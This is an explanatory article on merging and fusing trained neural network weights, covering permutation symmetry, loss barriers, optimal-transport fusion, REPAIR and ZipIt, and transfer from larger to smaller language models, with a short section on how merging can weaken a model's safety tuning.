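# Moving skills between trained neural networks by merging, fusing and grafting their weights, and what this does to safety

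## Where a network keeps a skill, and why averaging two networks can destroy it

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained neural networks into a single network, with little or no further training. Developers use it to give a model an ability that another model has, such as solving mathematics problems or working in a second language, without repeating the training. The idea grew out of research in the late 2010s on the geometry of neural network training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes it as a mainstream part of language model development. Some merged networks lose almost no performance, while others do no better than guessing. Much of the difference depends on where the original networks came from.

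### Weights, neurons and skills

A neural network turns an input, written as a list of numbers, into an output by passing it through a series of layers made of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training has ended. A large language model has billions of weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps that lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples.

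A skill such as translating French comes from many weights acting together, often spread over many layers. This design has no separate component for French that an engineer could remove. A single weight of 0.7 can't be interpreted without knowing which neuron sends the signal and which receives it, and this dependence on position is the main obstacle to moving skills between networks.

Most developers who want a specialised model start with a base model, which has already gone through long and expensive training on general data, and fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of examples. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes fine-tuning less expensive by freezing the base model's weights and training a small addition to them. In a layer whose weights form a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts almost 17 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 has two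 smaller tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, with about 65,500 numbers in all. The developer multiplies these two tables together and adds the result to the frozen weights.

Safety tuning trains a model to decline harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. It typically changes the weights in the same way as any other fine-tuning, so the tendency to refuse a request for a weapon design is stored among the weights that also produce grammar and arithmetic.

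### Three ways to combine two models

The oldest way to combine models is to run all of them on each input and average their outputs. Such a group, called an ensemble, tends to be accurate, but the memory and computation it needs grow in proportion to the number of models, as Singh and Jaggi (2019) point out in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*. Distillation avoids this growth by training a single model, the student, to imitate another's outputs. According to Singh and Jaggi, this takes about as much computation as training the student from scratch. Distillation also requires training data, which the owner of the original model may be unable to share.

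The third option is to edit the weights directly. The simplest method takes two networks of the same design and averages the weights at each position. The resulting network is no larger or slower than either original, and averaging requires no training.

Merging two networks takes less memory and computation than running both as an ensemble, but the results are usually somewhat worse. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) trained two image classifiers on different parts of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in a hundred categories. One network was trained on 20% of the examples from the first fifty categories and 80% from the rest, and the other on the reverse. They then matched up the networks' neurons and merged the two. The merged network had a lower test loss than either parent, though not a higher accuracy, and needed half the memory and computation of an ensemble.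 The ensemble and a single network trained on all the data both performed better than the merged network.

### The same function with its neurons swapped

A network with two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output) is enough to show why the matching step matters. Network B takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and computes

2·ReLU(x1) + 3·ReLU(x2).

Network B has two hidden neurons. The first reads x1, and the output layer multiplies its activation by 2. The second reads x2, and the output layer multiplies its activation by 3. Network A has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Since the output is a sum, the order makes no difference, and A and B give identical answers on every input. Averaging their weights position by position gives a third network that behaves quite differently.

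| Network | Neuron 1 reads | Neuron 2 reads | Output weights | Output on (1, −1) | Output on (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | x1 | x2 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A | x2 | x1 | 3 and 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Averaged weights | ½x1 + ½x2 | ½x1 + ½x2 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

On the input (1, −1), both parents compute 2·1 + 3·0 = 2. In the averaged network, each hidden neuron receives ½ − ½ = 0, so the output is 0. Both hidden neurons respond only to the sum of the inputs, so swapping x1 and x2 doesn't change the network's output. An ensemble of A and B would output 2, and so would a weight average if we first reordered A's neurons to match B's.

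The same freedom exists in networks of any size. A hidden layer has a table of incoming weights W1, a list of added constants b1, and a table of outgoing weights W2. For any permutation matrix P, a table of zeros and ones that reorders a list, we can replace W1 with P·W1, b1 with P·b1, and W2 with W2·Pᵀ, where Pᵀ undoes the reordering. The network still computes exactly the same function, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orderings, and L such layers have (n!)ᴸ. Ainsworth and colleagues calculated 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Their upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸².

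Nothing makes two training runs from different random starts settle on the same ordering. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that the damage appears in full-sized networks even when the two networks being averaged are reordered copies of one trained network, as A and B are here. Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Model Merging*, call the general problem destructive interference, in which merged weights overwrite information from the source models.

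### Loss barriers

To measure the damage, researchers walk in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and record the loss along the way. If θA and θB are the two lists of weights and L is the loss, each point on the line is a network with weights (1 − λ)θA + λθB, where λ runs from 0 to 1. Plain averaging is the case λ = ½. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two ends:

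barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θA + λθB) − ½(L(θA) + L(θB)).

In the two-neuron example, suppose the correct answer on (1, −1) is 2 and the loss is the squared error. Both networks have a loss of 0 and the midpoint has a loss of (2 − 0)² = 4, so the barrier on that input is 4. When the barrier between two networks is close to zero, they have linear mode connectivity ("mode" here means a low point of the loss). Many papers also describe such networks as lying in the same basin, a region of weight space where the loss stays low.

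The term comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They made two copies of one randomly initialised network and trained each to the end on the same images in a different random order. They then measured the error of networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two trained copies. For every network except a small digit classifier, the error rose to the level of random guessing, so starting from identical weights was not enough to ensure that the trained copies could be averaged.

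Next they trained a single network partway before copying it. Once ResNet-20, a small image classifier, had completed 3% of its training on the CIFAR-10 picture set, the two copies ended up with no appreciable barrier between them. ResNet-50 reached that point after 20% of its training on ImageNet, a much larger set. Splitting later also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, so the group repeated the test on two of the smaller networks with a full-length training run after the split, and the results hardly changed.

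### Why a shared base helps

Fine-tuning two models from one base is a late split of this kind, and Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang confirmed that it has the same effect in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020). They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network twice on each of several new sets of images, including photographs, sketches and chest X-rays, and found no barrier between the two fine-tuned versions. Pairs trained on the new images from random weights had clear barriers, even when both networks started from the same random weights.

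Song and Zheng give the usual explanation, that training the base model assigns each neuron a role and fine-tuning mostly preserves it, so neuron 7 does roughly the same job in both fine-tuned models. This would also explain why starting from identical random weights does not help, since a neuron in an untrained network has no role to preserve. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small disturbances during an early "chaotic" phase reliably make otherwise identical training runs diverge. They also found that this sensitivity fades quickly, and a finished base model is long past that phase.

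The distance between the two networks also matters. Song and Zheng cite a standard bound under which the loss at the midpoint exceeds the average loss of the two ends by at most (K/8)·‖θA − θB‖². K limits how sharply the loss surface curves, and ‖θA − θB‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. Averaging models that are close together can therefore add only a little loss. Neyshabur and colleagues measured a distance of 178 between two models fine-tuned on clip art and 822 between two trained on it from random weights. For chest X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, a much smaller gap, so distance probably only partly explains whether averaging works. The bound also does not imply that averaging will fail for models that are far apart.

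Averaging is safest when the networks are snapshots from a single training run. Averaging such snapshots is now a routine step in building large models. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the released base version of the language model A.X K2 is a weighted average of its last six training snapshots, taken about 1.6 billion tokens (word fragments) apart, and it consistently outperformed each of them.

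### What later work changed

By 2020 the evidence suggested that averaging works for models that share a base but not for models trained from different random starts. Later results have weakened both claims.

In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the barriers between separately trained networks come almost entirely from neuron order. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this with algorithms that search for a good reordering of one network before averaging. They eliminated the barrier between two ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the first such result for ResNets, but only when the networks were many times wider than usual. At standard width a barrier remained. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, reordering removed 67% of the barrier.

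Width may matter more than reordering. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged very wide networks from different random starts without reordering their neurons. At 32 times the standard width, the merged ResNet-20 lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 5.1 points with reordering. The loss barrier also came close to zero once they rescaled the merged network's output scores. In such wide networks, the two parents' neurons interfere little with each other, and the merged network's outputs closely resemble those of an ensemble. The experiments used only small image datasets, since the effect needs networks that are very wide for their task.

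Weight mixing and output mixing can complement each other. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) moved the weights of a wide ResNet-20 a tenth of the way towards those of a reordered partner, and its accuracy rose by about 0.18 percentage points on average. Combining both kinds of mixing gave slightly better accuracy than an ordinary ensemble.

Reordering neurons is not enough to align transformers, the design behind current language models. Transformers pass a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and the coordinate system of that list can be rotated without changing the model's outputs if every layer's weights compensate. Reordering neurons cannot undo such a rotation. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, therefore searched for the best rotation along with the best ordering. Between small image transformers on CIFAR-10,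 the barrier fell from 1.69 to 0.45 with reordering alone and to 0.00 with rotation as well. Between small language models of the GPT-2 type, it fell from 4.35 to 1.58 with reordering alone and to 0.41 with both.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method by transforming both models instead of one. For two separately trained copies of Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights, the barrier on Wikipedia text fell from 4.60 to 0.23. A barrier of 4.60 means a roughly hundredfold increase in perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, while a barrier of 0.23 means an increase of about a quarter. OLMo-7B kept a much higher barrier than Pythia models of similar size, and Li and Shen suspect that training data, starting weights and the course of optimisation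 all contributed to this difference. Their method assumes that both models have compatible designs and split text into tokens in the same way, and finding the right transformation requires a short training run on data.

The rule that a common base makes averaging safe also has exceptions. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that text classifiers fine-tuned from one base can settle in a few separate basins, and that models in different basins can generalise differently to unfamiliar data. The problem is worse when the models are fine-tuned for different tasks. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate version of several base models for each of eight language tasks, then merged the eight versions of each base. With most merging methods, the merged models lost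 an average of between 10% and 25% of the original accuracy.

Those averages hide large differences between tasks. With plain averaging of Qwen2.5-7B models, accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but accuracy on a small test of resolving pronouns collapsed from 78.9% to 19.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Cao and colleagues also merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA adapters, and in two thirds of the groups at least one task lost more than 30% of its score. Merging eight models at once is a severe test, because plain averaging applies each model's fine-tuning change at an eighth of its strength. Still, the choice of tasks predicted failure far better than the choice of merging method. Collapse correlated with differences between the models' internal activations, and hardly at all with direct conflicts between their weight changes.

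### Two safety questions

Whether two networks have a loss barrier between them depends on the data used to measure the loss. Two language models can have no barrier on Wikipedia text, yet merging them can produce a model that complies with requests one of them would have refused. Someone who moves a skill from a donor model into a host model therefore needs to test for more than a barrier on general text.

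Moving a skill from one network to another may also move unwanted behaviour. The donor's weights reflect everything in its training, and nothing marks which of them produce its programming ability and which produce a bias or a habit of deceiving users. Ainsworth and colleagues asked in their ethics statement whether merged models inherit their parents' biases, but left the question open. Li and Shen warn that merged models may inherit or amplify unsafe behaviour, but did not test this.

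The host's safety tuning may not cover a skill added by merging, even if the donor is harmless. Suppose the host's weights are θ + s, where θ is the base and s is the change made by safety training, and the donor's weights are θ + t, where t is the change that adds the skill. Their average is θ + ½s + ½t, which halves the safety change. This need not halve how often the model refuses, because a network's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. The merged model might still refuse nearly always, or hardly ever. Even keeping s at full strength may not be enough, because the host's developer chose the safety training for a model without the new skill. A host that used to give useless answers about breaking into computers may now give useful ones.

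Both questions require behavioural tests of the donor, the host and the merged model. The usual measure of refusal is the harmful response rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with.

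## Fusing two separately trained image classifiers with optimal transport

In 2019 Singh and Jaggi posted a method called OTFusion that matches the neurons of two networks before averaging their weights. It treats the matching as a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another as efficiently as possible. OTFusion moved a skill between small digit classifiers without retraining. With deeper networks, the fused network lost much of the original networks' accuracy, and later research has traced that loss to several causes.

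### Matching neurons as a transport problem

Suppose a layer of network A has n neurons and the same layer of network B has m. We can picture each neuron in A as a pile of earth of size 1/n, and each neuron in B as a hole of size 1/m. Moving earth from pile i to hole j has a cost of Cᵢⱼ per unit, which is low when the two neurons are similar. A transport map T is a table whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the amount moved from i to j. OTFusion looks for the map with the lowest total cost:

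minimise Σ Tᵢⱼ·Cᵢⱼ over all i and j,

where no entry of T is negative, each row adds up to 1/n and each column adds up to 1/m. Standard algorithms solve this exactly, in a time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Singh and Jaggi's layers had at most 600 neurons, and fusing two copies of VGG11, an image classifier with 11 layers, took about five seconds.

Singh and Jaggi measured the similarity of two neurons in two ways, each giving a distance that serves as the transport cost. The first is the straight-line distance between the neurons' incoming weights, which requires no data. The second is the distance between the neurons' responses when both networks process the same batch of inputs, which requires no labels. In practice, they used the values just before the ReLU step as the responses.

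The two measures performed about equally well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Fusing two networks with accuracies of about 97.7% gave a network with 95.66% accuracy when neurons were matched by their weights, and 95.78% when they were matched by their activations on 200 images. Plain averaging gave 73.84%. With activations from only ten images, accuracy averaged 75% and varied widely between runs.

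*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that when both layers have the same number of neurons, the optimal map pairs each neuron with exactly one partner. The map is then a permutation matrix divided by the number of neurons per layer. When the widths differ, some neurons have to be split. If A has two neurons and B has three, each neuron in A has a mass of ½ to send and each neuron in B receives ⅓. A's first neuron might send ⅓ to B's first neuron and ⅙ to B's third, while A's second neuron sends ⅓ to B's second and ⅙ to B's third. B's third neuron then corresponds to an equal mixture of A's two neurons. Researchers call such a map soft, and a one-to-one map hard. Unlike a hard map, a soft map generally changes A's outputs.

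### The layer-by-layer loop

OTFusion starts at the first hidden layer and works towards the output. Let W_A and W_B be the tables of weights coming into the current layer, with one row for each neuron. T′ is the map already found for the previous layer, which has m′ neurons in network B. At each layer the method takes four steps:

1. Realign A's incoming weights to the new order of the previous layer: Ŵ_A = m′·W_A·T′.
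2. Compute the costs between A's neurons and B's neurons, and solve for this layer's map T.
3. Put A's neurons in B's order: W̃_A = m·Tᵀ·Ŵ_A.
4. Average the two tables: W = ½(W̃_A + W_B).

The factors m and m′ cancel the fractions in the maps. The input and output units are already in the same order in both networks, so they need no matching. Step 4 can also use unequal proportions to give one network more influence.

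The two-neuron networks from the previous section show the loop at work. A's first neuron reads x2, so its incoming weights are (0, 1), and its second reads x1, with weights (1, 0). B has the same neurons in the opposite order. The costs are:

| | B's neuron 1 (reads x1) | B's neuron 2 (reads x2) |
|---|---|---|
| A's neuron 1 (reads x2) | 1.41 | 0 |
| A's neuron 2 (reads x1) | 0 | 1.41 |

Every row and column of T must add up to ½, so T has some number t in the top left and bottom right corners and ½ − t in the other two. The total cost is 2.82·t. Plain averaging keeps the neurons in their original order, which means t = ½ and a cost of 1.41. The cost is lowest, at 0, when t = 0. This map sends A's first neuron to B's second and A's second to B's first, which is the swap that separates the two networks.

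Step 3 then puts A's incoming weights in the order (1, 0), (0, 1). At the output layer, step 1 changes A's weights from 3 and 2 to 2 and 3. Both tables now equal B's, so the average is also B. On the input (1, −1) it gives the correct answer of 2, whereas plain averaging gave 0. Real networks are harder to fuse because most neurons in A have no exact counterpart in B.

### Moving the ability to recognise a 4

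Singh and Jaggi tested whether fusion could transfer one skill, recognizing the digit 4. They trained two small MNIST classifiers, each with three hidden layers. Network A was trained on all the 4s and 10% of the other digits, and network B on the remaining 90% and no 4s. On the full test set, A scored 89.78% and B scored 87.35%. B had far more training data, but about a tenth of the test digits are 4s, so it could score at most about 90%.

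The fused network scored 93.11% without any retraining. A network that got every 4 wrong could score at most about 90.2%, so the fused network must have recognised at least about three in ten of the 4s. The true share is probably much higher, since the network is unlikely to have got every other digit right. The activations came only from A's own images, so the two owners would not have had to share training data. Fusion also beat plain averaging when A and B had the same starting weights, and when the special digit was a 6.

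A second experiment used four networks with the same starting weights. Only the first was trained on any 4s, and the four split the other digits in portions of 10%, 30%, 50% and 10%. Each scored between 83.5% and 87.7% on its own. Fusion reached 93.6%, compared with 80.6% for plain averaging and 95.0% for an ensemble that ran all four. Singh and Jaggi knew which network could recognise a 4 and gave it by far the largest share of the average. Fusion scored between 91.67% and 92.72% with three other sets of shares that still favoured that network. Someone who didn't know which network had the skill would need examples of it to choose good shares.

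### Networks of different widths

Plain averaging is impossible when one network has more neurons per layer than the other. OTFusion can still fuse them, because a transport map does not have to be square. Singh and Jaggi repeated the digit experiment with B twice as wide as A and again reported a successful transfer.

Fusing a large VGG11 with 118 million weights into one with 3 million gave only a small benefit on CIFAR-10. Fusion lowered the small network's accuracy from 89.38% to 88.40%. Retraining then raised it to 89.85%, compared with 89.64% when the small network was retrained without fusion.

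Fusion was more useful for repairing a network after pruning, which removes neurons to make a model smaller. When Singh and Jaggi removed 90% of one layer of a VGG11, accuracy dropped from 90.3% to 81.5%. Fusing the original network into the pruned one raised accuracy to 89.4% without any data. The pruned network's remaining neurons have exact counterparts in the original, which is not the case for networks from separate training runs.

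### Losses on deeper networks

The results were much weaker for deeper classifiers trained on the same CIFAR-10 images from different random starting weights. The figures below are accuracies in percent.

| Networks fused | Parents | Plain average | OTFusion | Plain average, retrained | OTFusion, retrained | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two VGG11 | 90.31, 90.50 | 17.02 | 85.98 | 90.39 | 90.73 | 91.34 |
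| Two ResNet18 | 93.11, 93.20 | 18.49 | 77.00 | 93.49 | 93.78 | 93.89 |
| Four VGG11 | 90.31 to 90.51 | 10.00 | 73.31 | 12.40 | 90.91 | 91.77 |
| Six VGG11 | 90.31 to 90.51 | 10.00 | 72.16 | 11.01 | 91.06 | 91.85 |

Fusing two ResNet18 networks, each about 93% accurate, produced a network that was only 77% accurate. The result also depends on the settings, since an appendix reports 67.46% for the same pair with activation-based matching. The fused network would need retraining before it could replace either parent.

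Retraining recovered the lost accuracy, but it took up to 120 passes over the training data, and the final advantage was small. The retrained fusion of the two ResNet18 networks scored 93.78%, while further training of one parent alone gave 93.51%. Fusion made a larger difference with four or more networks. Their plain average stayed close to random guessing under every retraining schedule Singh and Jaggi tried, whereas the fused network recovered and slightly outperformed its parents. Retraining also requires training data, which removes one of the main reasons for merging weights.

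Singh and Jaggi blamed the losses on the way OTFusion searches for a match. The ideal method would choose the order of neurons in all layers together, but that takes far too much computation. OTFusion fixes the order one layer at a time and never revises it. This can go wrong when two neurons receive nearly the same inputs but have opposite effects on the next layer. Their incoming weights look alike, and OTFusion fixes the pairing before it reaches their outgoing weights, so it may match each neuron with the wrong partner. Averaging then cancels their outgoing weights.

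### A better search

Ainsworth and colleagues addressed this weakness in 2022 with Git Re-Basin, which uses only hard maps. They proved that finding the best joint order from the weights is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the best one.

Their practical method starts from the existing order of the neurons and visits the hidden layers in random sequence. At each layer, it finds the best order given the current order of the neighbouring layers, comparing both incoming and outgoing weights. It repeats this for all the hidden layers until nothing changes, which usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes. A slower method that used training data to adjust the order gave slightly better results.

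A poor search for matching neurons can't fully explain the barriers that remained between networks of ordinary width. Ainsworth and colleagues note that when neurons are matched by their activations, each layer's problem is independent of the others, so solving the layers one at a time still finds the best overall matching. Even so, averages of networks matched this way performed badly.

### Activations that shrink

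In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found another cause. The averaged networks' activations varied less and less between inputs as the signal moved through the layers. In an averaged network with 35 layers, the last activations were almost constant, so the network could barely distinguish one image from another.

The shrinkage follows from averaging two quantities that agree only partly. Let X₁ and X₂ be the responses of two matched neurons, with equal variance and correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

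Var(½X₁ + ½X₂) = ½(1 + ρ)·Var(X₁).

If the two neurons were identical, ρ would be 1 and averaging them would not reduce the variance. Jordan and colleagues found that matched neurons typically had a correlation of about 0.4, so averaging reduces the variance by 30%. The formula is exact only for the first layer. If every layer had the same effect, less than 3% of the variance would remain after ten layers.

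REPAIR corrects this after matching and averaging. For each neuron, it measures the mean and spread of the responses in both parents. It then rescales and shifts the merged neuron's responses so that their mean and spread equal the average of the parents' values. About 5,000 training images are enough to compute the corrections, which can be built into the weights so that the network does not grow.

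The correction raised the accuracy of two merged ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 from 66.0% to 94.1%, close to the original networks' 95.5%. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of merged ResNet-50 networks from under 1% to 56.5%, still about 20 points below the original networks. Doubling the width of ResNet-50 reduced that gap to about 13 points.

Jordan and colleagues also suggested why Ainsworth's group had merged ResNets successfully when Singh and Jaggi had not. Standard ResNets use batch normalisation, which at test time multiplies activations by fixed factors saved from training. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced it with layer normalisation, which recomputes the scale for every input and so counteracts the shrinkage. At eight times the usual width, matched and averaged ResNet-20 networks scored 90.3% with layer normalisation and 32.3% with batch normalisation. After REPAIR, they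 scored 93.2% and 94.4%, respectively.

This account fits the evidence well, although the original comparison was not quite like for like because Singh and Jaggi's ResNet18 networks had no batch normalisation. REPAIR also reduced the barrier in networks without normalisation, so shrinking activations probably contributed to Singh and Jaggi's 77% as well.

### Parents that learned different things

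Even with a good match and corrected activations, averaging relies on most neurons in one network having a counterpart in the other. In the digit experiment, A and B shared nine of their ten digits. Stoica, Bolya and colleagues (2023), in *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training*, studied parent networks with no categories in common. A dog classifier may have many neurons with no equivalent in a bird classifier, and pairing them anyway damages both skills.

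ZipIt can also merge two neurons from the same network. It puts the n neurons of A and the n neurons of B into one pool and measures how strongly their activations correlate on a sample of unlabelled images. It then repeatedly replaces the most correlated pair with their average until n neurons remain. If two neurons in A compute almost the same thing, merging them frees a place for a neuron that only B has.

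The ZipIt group trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks, four times as wide as usual, on separate halves of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. On all ten categories, ZipIt's merged network scored 79.1%, against 46.2% for Git Re-Basin and 87.4% for an ensemble. A single original network scored about 48%, because it was trained on only half of the categories. The method depends on spare capacity. In a similar test with CIFAR-100, merging neurons within a network gave no benefit when the networks were less than four times the usual width.

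ZipIt can also stop partway. The early layers are merged, and each parent's later layers remain separate and run side by side. Stoica and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 networks trained on separate sets of 200 ImageNet categories:

| Layers merged | Computation, relative to an ensemble | Accuracy on all 400 categories |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 50% | 8.6% |
| First 22 | 78% | 55.8% |
| First 10 | 90% | 60.9% |
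| None (ensemble) | 100% | 63.3% |

Each parent alone scored more than 35% on the same test, far better than the network with every layer merged. Keeping the later layers separate greatly improved accuracy but gave up most of the savings from merging. When the team merged four networks that classified dogs, pets and two collections of birds, average accuracy was 16.8% with nearly all layers merged and 65.3% with only the first ten merged.

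### Networks of different depths

OTFusion pairs layers by position, so both networks must have the same number of layers. *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) removes this restriction by matching layers before matching neurons. The method pairs the two networks' first hidden layers, and likewise their last. For the layers in between, it uses the pairing that preserves their order and has the smallest total difference between matched layers.

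Let C(j, i) be the difference between layer j of the deeper network and layer i of the shallower one, measured from their activations. The lowest cost S(i, j) of placing the first i shallow layers among the first j deep layers is

S(i, j) = min{ S(i, j−1), S(i−1, j−1) + C(j, i) }.

The first option leaves deep layer j without a partner, and the second pairs it with shallow layer i. Filling in a table of these values from the smallest case upwards gives the best pairing quickly.

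The shallower network then gets an extra layer wherever a layer in the deeper network has no partner. Each new layer passes its input on. This leaves the network's outputs unchanged, since ReLU has no effect on numbers that are already zero or positive. Once the depths are equal, OTFusion can fuse the two networks as usual.

Fusing a ResNet34 and a ResNet18, which had accuracies of 93.31% and 92.92% on CIFAR-10, produced a network with an accuracy of only 65.72%. After retraining, the fused network scored 93.67%, compared with 93.52% for the ResNet34 retrained by itself. On the harder CIFAR-100, fusing six alternating ResNet34 and ResNet18 networks produced one with an accuracy of 4.39%. Retraining raised this to 69.40%, while none of the six original networks exceeded 66.87% when retrained alone. A fused network's accuracy before retraining is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy afterward.

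Nguyen and colleagues could combine only networks from the same family, such as two ResNets, and their method did not cover transformers.

### Transformers

Transformers are harder to fuse because their signals split and rejoin. *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to carry the transport maps through each component. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so two different maps must be combined. Averaging them worked slightly better than weighting them by the size of the activations.

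Attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, multiplies a table of queries Q by a table of keys K. Reordering both with the same permutation P leaves the product unchanged, since (QP)(KP)ᵀ = QKᵀ. With hard maps, only the reordering of a third table, the values, therefore carries over to the next layer. Attention also has several parallel units called heads, and the first head of one model need not correspond to the first head of another, so Imfeld and colleagues matched neurons across all the heads at once.

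Imfeld and colleagues' main finding was that transformers fuse much better with soft maps than with hard ones. Two networks of equal width normally get a hard map, which matches each neuron to one partner, but a modified version of the transport problem gives a soft map, which spreads each neuron over several. Singh and Jaggi had found that soft maps slightly lowered a fused network's accuracy on MNIST, from 96.21% to 95.78%. Fusing two image transformers, each with about 92.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, gave 60.87% with soft maps and 24.50% with hard ones, while plain averaging gave 7.59%. Imfeld and colleagues credit the flexibility of soft maps, which suits the transformer's more complex design. The rotations that Theus and colleagues later used to align transformers are consistent with this explanation, because a rotation turns each neuron into a mixture of several others.

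One fused transformer had 60.87% accuracy and still needed retraining. On ImageNet, two parent networks with accuracies of 75.33% and 74.88% were fused into one that reached 75.80% after retraining. A plain average of the parents' weights reached 67.83% after retraining, and an ensemble of the parents reached 76.56%. The best results came after as little as a hundredth of the training steps the parents had needed. The method can also fuse transformers of different widths, but not of different depths.

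### Work since 2025

Recent methods mostly avoid averaging every neuron with a partner. *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version of optimal transport that matches only the most similar neurons and keeps the others separate. The user can choose how much to fuse, trading the accuracy of an ensemble against the smaller size of a single network. ZipIt offers a similar choice, but by layer rather than by neuron.

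*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) also reorders neurons, but it looks for an order in which one model's weights interfere as little as possible with the other model's features, rather than pairing similar neurons. The paper cites Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori (2026), who showed that adding the weights of separately trained models can approximately preserve each model's predictions on its own data. Their proof covers only simple networks and assumes that the two models' inputs have almost nothing in common.

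*Transport and Merge* (2026) also uses transport maps, but to fuse language models with different architectures. It changes only the host model's most active neurons.

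## Moving weights from a larger language model into a smaller one

A small language model and a large one usually differ in both depth and width, so their layers and neurons don't match one to one. *Neural Incompatibility* (2025) calls such structural differences a fundamental obstacle to moving knowledge between models of different sizes through their weights. In February 2026, Chenhang Cui, Binyun Yang and colleagues reported in *Transport and Merge* that weights from a model with 8 billion parameters (trained numbers) had improved models with 1 billion, most of them specialised in languages with little training data. The gains were small in most tests, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowledge that only the larger model had.

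Earlier methods relied more on training. According to *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025), a system called Seeking extracts the most sensitive parts of a large model, uses them as the starting values of a LoRA adapter on the small one, and then fine-tunes. A later method, LaTen, first aligns the two models with a little training.

### Matching features, then layers

Cui and colleagues run both models on the same 2,000 texts, taken from the host's language or specialism, and record the activations in every layer. Each position in a layer's list of activations is a feature. The cost of matching host feature i with donor feature j is

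Cᵢⱼ = 1 − ρ(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two features across the texts. Features that rise and fall together cost 0 to match, unrelated features cost 1, and features that move in opposite directions cost 2.

For each pair of layers, the method solves the transport problem with an added reward for spreading material out, which produces a soft map and allows a fast algorithm to compute it. At the usual setting, a donor feature with a correlation of 0.8 has about 3,000 times the weight of an unrelated one before the algorithm adjusts the row and column totals. The 1B Llama model has 16 layers and the 8B model has 32, so there are 512 pairs of layers, each with its own feature map.

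A second transport problem matches the layers. The cost of pairing host layer ℓ with donor layer m is the total transport cost of the feature map between them. The solution is a layer map R, where R(ℓ, m) is the share of donor layer m in host layer ℓ. A host layer can draw on several donor layers, whereas Nguyen and colleagues allowed each layer at most one partner. The group computes R once from the features entering a component and once from those leaving it. For each pair of layers, it then takes the square root of the product of the two values, so the result is high only if the layers match on both sets of features.

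### The fusion formula

With these maps, the new weights of host layer ℓ are

W_new = W_host + α · mask ⊙ ( Σₘ R(ℓ, m) · T_out · W_donor(m) · T_inᵀ − W_host ).

T_in and T_out are the feature maps for the inputs and outputs of each pair of layers, and ⊙ applies the mask, which switches the change on or off for each neuron. Inside the sum, T_inᵀ translates the host's features into the donor's, W_donor processes them, and T_out translates the result back. R then blends the results from all the donor's layers. Subtracting W_host gives the gap between the transported weights and the host's own, and the mixing strength α sets how much of that gap to close. If a host weight is 0.40, the transported weight is 1.00 and α is 0.1, the new weight is 0.46.

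The mask selects the 128 neurons in each weight table that are most active on the 2,000 texts, and the others keep their original weights. Mixing strengths of about 0.05 to 0.15 worked best on a Malay benchmark, so even the selected neurons keep at least 85% of their own weights. Larger values lowered scores in several subjects, perhaps because they brought in mismatched or noisy information.

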